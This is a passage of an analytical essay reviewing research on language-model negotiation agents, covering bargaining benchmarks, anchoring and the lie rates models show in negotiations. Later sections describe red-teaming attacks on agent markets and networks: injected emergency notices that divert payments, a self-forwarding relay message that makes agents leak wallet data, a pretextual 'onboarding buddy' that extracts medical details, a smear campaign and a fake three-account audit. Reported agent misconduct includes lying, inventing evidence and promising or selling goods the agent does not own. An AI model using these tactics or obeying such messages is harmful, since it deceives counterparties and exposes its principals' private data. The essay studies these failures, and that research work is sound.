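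GPT-5.1 made no losses in 1,000 ordinary games, which is hard to explain by general agreeableness. But the buyers in those games weren't instructed to demand a ruinous price, while many of the generated tactics included such a demand. A fairer comparison would have buyers insist on $2 a bean with no reason, with a believable lie, and with an absurd lie. If agreeableness were the whole cause, all three would produce similar losses, whereas under the training-gap explanation the absurd lie would produce the largest.

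Arithmetic errors could also produce losses, and the size of the buyer's budget makes them easier to miss. Ten beans at $4 each cost $40, so a buyer with $30 cannot buy all ten without leaving the seller with a loss. An offer of the whole $30 for all ten may look generous to a seller that starts with no cash, but it is only $3 a bean. One published tactic offers $5 for the seller's beans, which is a good price for one bean but a terrible one for ten, and a small model could easily confuse the two.

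Older models made mistakes of this sort. Bianchi and colleagues found that in 20 percent of its haggling games, GPT-3.5 misread the seller's production cost of 40 as the price it was supposed to get. Arithmetic error alone is a less convincing explanation for GPT-5.1, because it made no such errors in the 1,000 ordinary games.

Strange messages might still cause errors by distracting the model. In one game from the 2024 study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were dividing a sum of money, and GPT-3.5 kept proposing an impossible exchange. GPT-4 recognised the mistake and corrected it twice, but ended up offering most of its money. GPT-3.5 had no deceptive plan, but its proposals seem to have distracted GPT-4 from its goal. An absurd pretext could have the same effect on a seller that doesn't believe it.

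A search that tries thousands of varied messages will find rare failures that a few hand-written tests would miss, whatever causes them. Huang and colleagues describe the tactics as reliably successful, but their results for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash better fit occasional success over many attempts. Occasional failures can still do harm, since a real attacker can also try many times, but they are weaker evidence that the absurdity itself is effective.

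These explanations can all be partly true, and the sellers' private reasoning in the losing games could help separate them. A seller that writes "I must comply with the treaty" has believed a lie, while one that writes "$5 is above my $4 cost" has probably misread the offer. For Qwen3-4B, arithmetic error and general weakness seem at least as likely as a gap in training. A training gap is more plausible for GPT-5.1, but that explanation depends on the contrast with familiar tactics, for which there are no figures.

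### Bad deals that do not count as losses

The loss rates also miss most ways manipulation can hurt a seller. Suppose a seller that would normally sell five beans at $6 hears an absurd story and sells seven at $4.01. Its gain falls from $10 to 7 cents, but the game still counts as safe because the price is above $4. A tactic could take almost all of a seller's surplus in every game and still have a loss rate of zero. The researchers plotted the full range of outcomes but gave no average prices, so their results don't show how much the tactics cost sellers in deals inside the bargaining range.

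*SocialReasoning-Bench*, another project from the same Microsoft lab, does measure this. It scores a deal from 0, when the counterpart gets everything, to 1, when the agent's principal does. The tested agents acted as buyers and scheduled meetings on a principal's behalf. They ran on GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and their counterpart always ran on Gemini 3 Flash.

All four models scored at or near zero in the marketplace, even against ordinary sellers. They almost always completed the purchase, but at close to the highest price their principal would pay. Under familiar bargaining pressure, current models may therefore avoid outright losses but still give away nearly all the surplus.

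*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) points out that when a language model plays the counterpart, an agent's score also depends on which model that is. Every buyer in the coffee experiment was GPT-5.1, so the results may depend partly on that choice.

### A partial follow-up

SocialReasoning-Bench also comes closest to replicating the coffee experiment on newer models. In some runs, the counterpart used carefully designed attacks or whimsical tactics generated from Wikipedia. Agents refused to deal with these counterparts more often in the marketplace than in scheduling, where only Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused with any frequency.

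When GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash engaged with an adversarial counterpart to schedule a meeting, they got substantially worse times than with an honest one. Adversarial sellers made little difference in the marketplace, but this is weak evidence that the buyers resisted manipulation, because their scores were already near zero and had little room to fall.

The follow-up supports the claim that hostile counterparts can still influence 2026 models, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of absurdity. According to Microsoft's *Generating data*, a guide to the benchmark, the hand-crafted and whimsical attacks can be run separately. The published summary combines them, so the worse meeting times could be due mainly to the conventional, hand-crafted attacks. Each whimsical attack aims to extract private information, worsen the outcome, or get the agent to skip its checks. Comparing each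 kind with a plain request that has the same aim would show whether the strange stories make the attacks more effective.

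## Machine and human bargaining compared

The coffee game had no human sellers, but other researchers have compared people and models on the same exercise or had them negotiate with each other. Most of the models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, and results vary considerably between models.

### Listening and giving ground

In the house negotiation described earlier, the seller's floor was $225,000 and the buyer's ceiling was $235,000. Shah and colleagues took this exercise from Heddaya and colleagues, whose 2023 dataset also contains transcripts of people bargaining over the house. Shah and colleagues compared those transcripts with 100 negotiations between copies of each of four small OpenAI models.

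Active listening and empathetic probing (drawing out the other side's situation and responding to it) made up 30 percent of the strategies people used, but less than 5 percent of any model's. Some models relied more than people did on naming a price and gradually conceding, which made up 50 percent of GPT-4.1-nano's strategies and 34 percent of GPT-4o-mini's, compared with 18 percent of people's. One possible reason for these differences is that assistants learn mostly from conversations in which the user asks and the model answers.

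To compare how negotiators gave ground, Shah and colleagues fitted a curve to each side's offers:

*y*(*x*) = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*)

Here *x* is the round and *y* is the offer. The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1, so the offers start near one level, pass through a centre *d*, and settle near another level 2*b* away. The size of *a* determines how abruptly the offers change, and *c* helps determine when.

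Suppose a seller lowers the price of the chair from about $100 to about $80 over eight rounds, so that *d* is 90 and *b* is 10. With *a* = −1 and *c* = −4, the seller still asks $97.60 in round 3, drops to $82.40 by round 5, and hardly lowers the price after that. With *a* = −0.25 and *c* = −1, the same drop takes all eight rounds.

Shah and colleagues summarise the difference in a rigidity index, where *T* is the number of rounds:

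1 − 1.32 / (|*a*| × *T*)

Offers move at two thirds of their top speed or faster for 1.32/|*a*| rounds. This period lasts 1.32 rounds for the first seller and 5.28 for the second, so their indices are about 0.84 and 0.34. A high index means that concessions come in a short burst between periods of firmness, and a low one means that they come steadily.

| | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity | Median price |
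|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.64 | 0.72 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.39 | 0.61 | $228,500 |
| o4-mini | 0.11 | 0.56 | $226,300 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.22 | 0.74 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.008 | 0.58 | $225,000 |

The models conceded in much the same pattern as humans when selling, but not when buying. Shah and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1-mini was too compliant as a buyer. But its instructions may have set $225,000 as its target. A buyer that opens at its target and gets it has no reason to change its offer, and flat offers could produce a low index even if the buyer wasn't compliant.

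The fits are also fragile, because each curve has four adjustable numbers but is fitted to about six offers at most. Negotiations lasted five or six rounds on average. The paper also describes *d* in two ways, as the centre of a negotiator's offers and as the opening offer. It can't be the opening offer, because *d* is $230,500 for human buyers and $229,500 for human sellers, and a buyer who opened above the seller's price would have had nothing left to negotiate.

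In further runs, one side had a stronger position. When the buyer had other houses to choose from and was in no hurry, the median price with GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini rose to $235,000, the most the buyer could pay. A stronger buyer should pay less, so these models seem to have handled bargaining power badly. No people played these versions, so we don't know how much the models' results differ from those of people.

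### Building trust in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each leading a European power before the First World War, negotiate in private and then move their forces at the same time. Promises are not binding, so trust matters more than it does when a buyer pays for a chair and receives it immediately.

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label messages from 4,000 human games with eight tactics. Three were about the game: discussing moves, giving reasons and sharing information about other players. The other five were building rapport, apologizing, complimenting, reassuring and sharing personal thoughts. Three open models then wrote replies at 1,000 points in those games. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, a Llama model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1,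 and Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral.

People did more to build rapport, and all three models offered less reassurance and shared fewer personal thoughts than people did. In the published examples, people joke, sulk and admit that they may change their minds, while the models tend to offer stock assurances about the strength of the alliance. Magistral came closest to the human mix of tactics. The R1-trained Llama was furthest from it and often praised an alliance without proposing a move.

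Li and colleagues also counted words related to credibility (including commitment and affiliation), reasoning and emotion. The models used credibility words 1.4 to 2 times as often as people did. The table shows the average rates, with arrows for the change after training on human messages.

| | Credibility | Reasoning | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.317 | 0.253 | 0.184 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.455 → 0.438 | 0.284 → 0.270 | 0.138 → 0.138 |
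| Magistral | 0.505 → 0.513 | 0.181 → 0.176 | 0.154 → 0.156 |
| R1-trained Llama | 0.630 → 0.642 | 0.179 → 0.185 | 0.205 → 0.206 |

The training data consisted of 18,420 messages from phases of the game in which a player gained territory. Training brought the models' tactics modestly closer to people's, most clearly in rapport, compliments and apologies. Llama-3.1-8B also moved about an eighth of the way to the human rate of credibility words, but the other two models moved slightly away from it.

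Sounding more human may not help a model win. Among human players, discussing moves and building rapport were associated with larger gains of territory, after controlling for how much each player wrote. Offering reassurance and sharing personal thoughts, the two tactics the models lacked most, were associated with smaller gains. It is unclear whether these tactics caused the smaller gains, since a player whose position is collapsing may need to reassure others more. Li and colleagues did not test whether the trained models won more games.

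### Playing against business students

Stronger models can bargain at least as well as people who have studied negotiation. For *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) recruited students at the end of a negotiation course at an elite American business school. In one exercise, the students sold a property to GPT-5 and negotiated only the price. Across 68 completed deals, GPT-5 took 60.3 percent of the surplus, which would be about $24 of the $40 surplus in the chair example.

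The students always played the seller, and no two students negotiated this sale with each other. If the exercise favours buyers, part of GPT-5's advantage came from playing the buyer.

In a second exercise, a recruiter and a job candidate negotiated seven terms, and students played both roles. The students took 53.8 percent of the surplus in 40 deals, which was not significantly more than GPT-5's share. They had just been coached in this type of negotiation, and GPT-5 had extra prompts that made it track what the counterpart wanted and plan each round.

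Zhu and colleagues used a third exercise, also about a job offer, to measure value creation. They compared 23 pairs of students with pairs of identical models. In the table, a score of 1 means that the pair obtained the largest possible joint surplus.

| Pair | Ordinary prompts | With tracking and planning |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.874 | – |
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 |
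| Grok-3 | 0.854 | 0.962 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |

With ordinary prompts, GPT-5 did significantly better than the students, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did significantly worse. With the extra prompts, no model did significantly worse than the students. Whether an agent bargains better than a person therefore depends on both the model and how its developers have set it up.

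### The pull of the first offer

When people bargain, the final price tends to drift towards the first number mentioned, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025), seller agents deliberately used anchoring in price negotiations, and the researchers concluded that it influences models as it does humans.

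The cleanest way to measure the effect of an opening price is to change that price and nothing else. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025) does this with a camera that the seller first offers at either $520 or $550.

| Buyer | Average price after $520 | Average price after $550 | Average price when buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $432.10 | $444.60 | $422.60 |
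| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $455.40 | $470.20 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $476.00 | $481.40 | $485.60 |

When the opening price was $30 higher, the buyer paid $5 to $15 more. Naming a price first helped the two Pro models but not Flash.

Newer models appear to follow the first offer even more closely. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, had copies of a model haggle 100 times, with the seller's cost drawn at random between 20 and 40 and the buyer's limit between 60 and 80. They scaled prices from 0 at the seller's cost to 1 at the buyer's limit. The rank correlation between the scaled opening and final prices was 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

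Part of that correlation may come from how they rescaled the prices. Suppose every seller opens at 50 and every deal closes at 45, whatever the cost and limit. With a cost of 20 and a limit of 60, the rescaled opening price is 0.75 and the rescaled final price is 0.625. With a cost of 40 and a limit of 80, they are 0.25 and 0.125. The rescaled prices are correlated even though the actual prices never change. This is a real concern because Ríos and colleagues also found that sellers with quite different costs tended to open at 50 or another multiple of 5. The correlations are consistent with anchoring, but the camera experiment is better evidence for it.

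The same study compared six models from 2024 and 2025 with each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to do better than its opponents as both buyer and seller. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a strong seller but a weak buyer, and GPT-4.1 mini was weak in both roles. When Gemini 2.5 Pro made the first proposal to GPT-4.1 mini on how to divide 100 units, it kept an average of 83.

The models also responded differently to the size of the bargaining range. In games between copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, sellers did better than buyers until the range reached about 50 units. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the threshold was about 65. Ríos and colleagues tested the assumption that better reasoning leads models towards one common strategy, and found that each model had its own.

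### A bid that falls

A buyer's bids normally rise. In a negotiation that Oh and colleagues published, GPT-4o-mini is buying a bicycle from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and its bid goes down:

1. The seller asks $450 and later comes down to $400.
2. The buyer bids $350.
3. The seller refuses but offers $375.
4. The buyer bids $340.

The two still reach a deal, at a price Oh and colleagues do not report.

Talks with a human seller would probably have stalled at the fourth step. The buyer's $350 bid showed that it would pay $350, so the seller could hold out for that amount after the bid dropped to $340. People also tend to answer a concession with one of their own, but here the seller came down $25 and the buyer then lowered its bid by $10, widening the gap from $25 to $35. Since another concession might bring another cut, a sensible seller would stop conceding, and many people would also take offence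 and leave. A buyer needs a reason to lower a bid, such as having just noticed a crack in the frame.

An agent that judges each offer separately has no such objection. The bicycle cost the seller $300, so a sale at $340 still makes a $40 profit. In a second bicycle dialogue, the seller describes the buyer's offer in its private reasoning as "still a decent profit" and accepts it. A seller that always splits the difference would even reward the lower bid, since the midpoint drops from $362.50 to $357.50.

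The buyer was probably not using a clever tactic. In its private reasoning, it described $375 as above its maximum budget, but the exercise lists its limit for the bicycle as $400. Misreading the limit would explain why it refused $375, but not why it lowered its bid instead of repeating $350. Oh and colleagues say that such exchanges are frequent among small models but give no count, and they did not try the falling bid on people.

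### Deception when profit is the goal

Developers can also train an agent directly on profit. In reinforcement learning, the agent negotiates many times, and each update makes the moves that earned more money more likely. If profit is the only reward, training reinforces a false claim that lowers the price as much as a true one. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues (2026) trained agents to earn more, deception and other behaviours increased, although the deception may not have produced the extra profit.

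Even without such training, models lie at very different rates. In negotiations between models, Zhu and colleagues measured lie rates of about 11 percent for Grok-4, 32 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34 percent for GPT-5.2 and 40 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Rates were often higher when price was the only term. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23 percent with several terms to 50 percent with price alone, and the rate for o4-mini on its high reasoning setting rose from 6 to 47 percent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that negotiating only about price leaves more room for claims nobody can check, such as costs, deadlines and quotes from elsewhere.

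Negotiators who lied more than their counterparts tended to get a larger share of the surplus, but the advantage looks small. Zhu and colleagues estimate it at 3.23 percentage points for each unit of difference in lie rates. If one unit is the difference between never lying and always lying, the gap in lie rates between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 would correspond to an advantage of less than one percentage point.

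Oh and colleagues view deception more favourably. They compared a plain market with one where both sides could mislead each other, and report that buyers' scores were higher and deals about 10 percentage points more common in the second. But nearly all the increase in deals came from a version in which the buyer could also choose among several products. With a single product, the average deal rate across the five models rose only from 78.4 to 78.6 percent, and the buyers' average score rose from 1.20 to 1.27 on a scale that goes up to 3.

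A profit score can also encourage better reasoning about the other side. Oh and colleagues changed only the buyers' prompt, adding a formula that rewarded low prices and an instruction to estimate the seller's cost and keep revising it. In ten dialogues with GPT-4o as the buyer, the share of private sentences about the seller's costs, profits or likely moves rose from 2 to 26 percent. Its average score when buying a single product rose from 1.12 to 1.61. The prompt asked for this reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would discover it by pursuing profit alone.

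### Whether machines need a theory of their own

Oh and colleagues ask whether developers should steer models towards human styles of negotiation or work out new ones that suit the models' strengths. Behind this is a broader question about theory. The mathematics of bargaining already covers agents, since Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to any two parties that meet its conditions. The dispute is about theories of how negotiators behave. The argument for a separate one runs as follows:

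1. Theories of human negotiation predict what a tactic will do from people's interests, beliefs, feelings and shared customs.
2. Some tactics that work on agents, such as injection, act on none of these.
3. Agents also react differently from people to ordinary moves, such as a falling bid.
4. These differences are common to language-model agents and will last.
5. So theories of human negotiation will often be wrong about agents, which need a theory of their own.

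**Injection as fraud.** Critics of premise 2 can point out that people fall for impersonation too, and that some injections work like forged letters. Even where that comparison holds, theories of negotiation barely cover forged letters, which people usually leave to auditors and the police. A counterpart can put an injection in any message with almost no effort, so an agent may have to deal with forgery routinely when bargaining. The comparison therefore weakens the case for an entirely new theory, but suggests that research on fraud would be as useful for agents as research on negotiation.

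The MIT competition is weak support for premise 3 because people wrote its prompts. A person thought of the injection in Inject+Voss and took the agent's stock question from a manual for human negotiators. The results on warmth and dominance also compare prompts that people wrote. A defender of the premise can reply that the sender's prompt doesn't determine how the counterpart responds, and that apparently nobody told GPT-4o-mini to cut its bid or Gemini's sellers to open at round numbers. But even a plain prompt can produce behaviour that looks like a trait of the model, as the $225,000 target may have done in the house negotiations.

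Premise 4 is the weakest because the evidence covers only one generation of models. The falling bid comes from two models released in 2024, and the evidence on listening and trust comes from small models. Some failures have already disappeared in newer models. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 got its calculations right only 5.4 percent of the time and GPT-5 99.6 percent, while Grok improved from 15.3 percent in version 3 to 93.5 percent in version 4. A theory based on the older models would have treated poor arithmetic as a basic feature of machine bargaining.

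Anchoring has persisted in newer language models. Bianchi and colleagues found it in earlier models, and Ríos and colleagues chose newer ones partly to see whether it had gone away. Because people anchor too, its persistence is evidence for a shared theory of human and machine bargaining, though supporters of a separate theory can cite it as well.

Models of the same generation also differ from each other. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* covers more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in strategic games, and reports that some model families responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational. People vary as well, and a theory can allow for variation if it explains the source. For models, the explanation would have to link differences in training to differences in bargaining, but studies so far mostly record the differences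 without explaining them. Until someone finds that link, a principal can learn more from testing the model it plans to use, and retesting when the developer replaces it, than from general claims about machines.

Unlike a person, an agent can negotiate with a copy of itself, and this difference should persist across model generations. In the experiments by Oh and colleagues, most models closed more deals with opponents from the same family. A possible explanation comes from the study of seven frontier models, in which models cooperated with copies of themselves because they expected the copy to choose as they did. They cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices they expected to match their own. Human negotiators can seldom count on the other side to reason exactly as they do, so there has been little need for theories of human bargaining to cover this case.

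## From one negotiation to markets and networks

Most of the experiments so far involved two agents and one deal. An agent in a real market will deal with many others, some of which will also deal with each other. A single agent is robust if a hostile counterpart can't leave its principal much worse off than an honest one would. For a system of agents to be robust, this must hold for every principal, including those whose agents never exchanged a message with the attacker.

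Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) makes a common claim in this field, that individually safe agents can still form an unsafe system. The weaker version, which few people would dispute, is that testing an agent alone misses weaknesses that appear when another agent attacks it. The stronger version is that a system could fail even if every agent in it passed a hostile one-to-one test. To support the stronger version, researchers need to find failures that can't be detected by examining one conversation at a time.

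### Six parties and a saboteur

In an early test with more than two parties, *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) had six GPT-4 agents negotiate over a project such as an airport. A contract covered five issues and needed the support of five parties, including the project's proposer and its funder. Of the 720 possible contracts, about 55 were acceptable to enough parties. In some runs, the researchers instructed one agent to be greedy or to sabotage the talks.

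| Group | Talks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All six willing to compromise | 81% |
| One greedy agent that wanted limits on the project | 57% |
| Greedy proposer | 27% |
| Saboteur that chose its own victim | 63% |
| Saboteur with an assigned victim | 58% |

A greedy agent did about as much damage as a saboteur, and far more when it was the proposer. A less capable agent could also hurt the whole group. When GPT-3.5 played the proposer and GPT-4 played everyone else, the success rate fell from 81 to 50 percent.

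The saboteur's effect is less certain than it looks in the table. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran each version 20 times, so the drop from 81 to 63 percent is a difference of three or four negotiations. The test was also stricter with a saboteur present, because the contract then had to satisfy all five other parties, while an ordinary group could leave out any one of four of its members. The other agents often noticed that the saboteur's proposals went against the majority and kept looking for a deal without the saboteur.

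### A market of 400 agents

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market with 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an agent. Customers wanted Mexican food in one version and a contractor in the other. Their agents searched a catalogue, questioned businesses, received proposals and paid for one.

An order satisfied a customer only if it included every item and amenity they had asked for, such as outdoor seating. A satisfactory order was worth twice the average price of those items. With an average price of $20, a customer who paid $20 gained $20 if the order met every request and lost $20 if it didn't.

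When the software gave agents the three best matches, several models came close to the best possible result. When agents had to search for themselves, the proprietary models still did better than a simple rule of choosing the cheapest business with the right menu. But they made worse choices when the list of search results was longer. As the list grew from three businesses to 100, customers' total gain in the restaurant market fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

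The researchers tested manipulation by changing how a business described itself. They used six strategies, one of which was an honest description that served as a baseline. The other five were fake credentials, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, and two injections. The stronger injection was written as an emergency notice and falsely claimed that the authorities had closed one competitor and were investigating others.

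| Customer's model | Credentials, reviews and scare stories | Injections |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Stronger one diverted some payments |
| GPT-4o | Some effect | Diverted all payments in many cases |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Clear effect, especially credentials and reviews | Diverted all payments in many cases |

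*Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's own summary of the research, makes stronger claims than the paper about the last two rows. It reports that the injecting business received every payment from these three models and that Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all the tactics.

The injections harmed both the customers they misled and honest businesses, which lost sales even though nobody had attacked their agents. If most customers used GPT-4o, a business that refused to inject could expect few sales when competing with one that did, so honest sellers would be under pressure to copy the tactic.

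### Taking the first proposal

Competition normally protects a buyer better than skilful bargaining does. Suppose three sellers offer the same chair, each will accept as little as $60, and the buyer will pay up to $100. A buyer that collects all three proposals can use them to bargain the price down to nearly $60. If its agent accepts the first proposal below $100, the fastest seller can ask for $95. The buyer then gains $5 instead of nearly $40, even though no one lied or injected instructions.

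Agents in Magentic Marketplace behaved much like the second buyer. The table shows which proposal they accepted, according to Microsoft's summary.

| Customer's model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Bansal and colleagues describe a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the business that answers first. The smallest advantage they report is for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent.

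The multiples are rough. Each of these percentages is a whole number of fifteenths, which suggests about 15 purchases per model, so one purchase would move a rate by almost 7 percentage points. The businesses were identical in a related test of search rankings. If they were identical here too, the customers lost nothing by accepting the first proposal, but the agents could not have known that without waiting for the others.

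Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the manipulation tests but still accepted the first proposal almost every time. That supports the stronger claim about systems, because nothing goes wrong in the conversation between the customer and the fastest seller. The harm is visible only when someone compares the accepted proposal with the ones the agent didn't wait for.

### Attacks on a live network

Microsoft's next test used a live network inside the company with more than 100 agents, running on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5. Each agent acted for a human and could post on a forum, send private messages, make payments and trade. A timer activated each agent every few minutes, and by the time of the test they had weeks of shared history.

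In one attack, Microsoft Research sent one agent a single message, presented as a relay game, with instructions to hand over private data from its principal's wallet and pass the instructions to another agent of its choice. All six agents in the test group received the message and gave up the data. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then it had used over 100 language-model calls at the principals' expense.

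Wallet data would be useful in a negotiation, since a seller who knows a buyer's balance can better estimate the most the buyer will pay. But the relay doesn't demonstrate a weakness specific to networks. Each of the six agents disclosed private data because a message asked for it, and a one-to-one test with the same message could have revealed that weakness. The network let the attacker exploit it in all six agents with one message.

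In another attack, the attacker told an agent, without revealing the purpose, that it was an "onboarding buddy" for a second agent and should ask about that agent's setup. The first agent wrote its own friendly questions, and over five messages the second disclosed its principal's medical schedule, preferred pharmacy, emergency contact and disability accommodation. A buyer could likewise have a third agent ask a seller's agent for the lowest price the seller would accept. The third agent would be unfamiliar and have no stake in the price, and the seller might never connect the leak with the buyer.

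### How far a message spreads

Whether a message like the relay spreads depends on two numbers. Let *p* be the probability that an agent complies when it receives the message, and let *k* be the number of others that a complying agent forwards it to. Each complying agent then leads to *kp* new ones on average. After *n* steps, the expected number of newly complying agents is

(*kp*)<sup>*n*</sup>

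This number grows if *kp* is greater than 1 and shrinks towards zero if *kp* is less than 1.

| | *k* = 2, *p* = 0.6 | *k* = 1, *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| New complying agents for each one before | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Expected number after 10 steps | 6.2 | 0.35 |
| Expected number after 20 steps | 38 | 0.12 |

The agents in the first column refuse four times as often as those in the second, but the number of copies of the message grows only in the first column, because each agent there that complies sends two copies.

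Even if messages spread on average, a particular message can die out. With *k* = 2 and *p* = 0.6, a message sent to one agent dies out two times in three, usually because the first few agents refuse it. An attacker can reduce this risk by contacting several agents at the start. With five, the chance that all five chains die out is about 13 percent. With *k* = 1 and *p* = 0.9, every chain eventually ends, but if the first agent complies, an average of ten agents comply, including the first.

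In Microsoft's relay, each agent forwarded the message to one other, so *k* was 1, *kp* could not exceed 1, and the message continued without multiplying. Six agents in a row would all comply 53 percent of the time if *p* were 0.9, but less than 5 percent of the time if *p* were 0.6, so compliance was probably high in that group. However, one run with six agents is weak evidence about the rest of the network.

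The calculation supports the stronger claim better than the relay does. An agent that obeys such a message one time in ten would look fairly safe in a one-to-one test. If it forwards the message to 20 others whenever it obeys, *kp* is 2 and the number of copies doubles at every step. No single compliance rate is safe for every network, because the threshold, 1/*k*, depends on how many others an agent can contact.

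Real networks differ from this model in two ways. First, they are finite, so copies increasingly land on agents that have already seen the message. If agents ignore repeats and *kp* starts at 1.2, the spread slows and then starts to shrink once about a sixth of the network has received the message. Second, agents that share a model tend to respond alike, so a message that works or fails on one copy of GPT-4o will probably do the same on the next. As with the tactics generated from Wikipedia, an average *p* of 0.6 could therefore hide some messages that almost every agent obeys.

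### A smear and a false audit

A false claim can also gain support as more agents repeat it. In a third attack, Microsoft Research got one agent to post on the forum that another was behaving suspiciously, and nudged a few more to upvote the post and comment on it. The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 comments from the original poster. Some agents invented supporting evidence. One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

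In a market where buyers choose sellers by reputation, an honest seller could lose its customers because of such a thread. Testing the agents one at a time would probably reveal the first agent's mistake, but would be much less likely to reveal the later agents' mistakes, because they were responding to what looked like a growing consensus.

A fourth attack exploited the precaution of confirming a claim with other sources. The attacker registered three accounts with official-sounding names. All three contacted the same agent about a nonexistent audit, and each named the other two as people who could confirm it. One agent received all three messages within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had been messaging and a summary of each conversation. Another agent added text from the attacker to its own system prompt.

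The precaution failed because the agent treated three messages from one person as independent confirmations. Suppose the agent first gives the audit a 10 percent chance of being real, which is odds of 1 to 9, and a confirmation is three times as likely if the audit is real as if it is fake. Three independent confirmations multiply the odds by 27, to 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75 percent. If one person controls all three accounts, the second and third messages add no evidence, and the odds rise only to 1 to 3, or 25 percent. The agent's reasoning would be correct if the accounts belonged to independent strangers, and nothing in the messages shows that they belong to one person.

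Some agents refused, and one replied that "a chorus is not a credential". A few had become more cautious during the test without specific instructions to do so. One wrote a statement of privacy principles that became a top post on the forum, and other agents later used its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Caution can spread through a network as well as harm. Microsoft Research gives no refusal rates, so it isn't clear how much protection this caution provided.

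### Promising one item to two buyers

More recent models can cause trouble in a market even without an attacker. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated a second-hand market with 100 agents, using goods and prices from a public sample of eBay listings. They ran it for 30 simulated days, once each with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. They then continued copies of each market for seven more days, with one of five models taking over 20 of the agents. Those agents had ordinary instructions, ordinary instructions with sales targets and deadlines added, or orders to exploit other traders. These combinations gave 45 runs.

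Under ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. In one case, a seller running on GPT-5.5 promised its only tablet to two people. Each conversation looked normal on its own, and the problem appeared only when someone compared both with the seller's inventory.

Targets and deadlines increased the number of double promises from 71 to 107, although agents were still instructed to list only what they owned. Much of that increase came from agents making more deals, with agreed deals rising from 1,457 to 1,921. Double promises per 100 deals rose from about 4.9 to 5.6.

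Double promises are probably the best evidence for the stronger claim, because testing either conversation alone would reveal nothing wrong. But the market's rules are partly the cause, since BazaarBench doesn't reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer. A platform that did would prevent this failure with any model.

The next table shows how often a seller's deal went through on the platform even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller claimed.

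| Seller's model | Ordinary instructions | Orders to exploit others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 had nearly the same rate under ordinary instructions but responded very differently to a dishonest principal, so a test with only ordinary instructions would not have distinguished them. The small change for GPT-5.4-mini isn't a sign of honesty, since it tried 22 times under both sets of instructions to list items it didn't own.

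The platform's operator would have seen little in its own figures to raise concern. Buyers and sellers confirmed 86 percent of agreed deals under ordinary instructions and 83 percent under orders to exploit. Average earnings per agent rose from $20 to $33 a week, mostly because sellers sold goods they had never held.

Wang and colleagues recalculated the results assuming that inspection before payment always reveals a missing or misdescribed item and that the buyer then refuses it. Earnings were $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under instructions to exploit. Nearly all the extra profit from cheating disappeared, because it had depended on the fact that goods went unchecked in the simulated market.

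### Simulated towns

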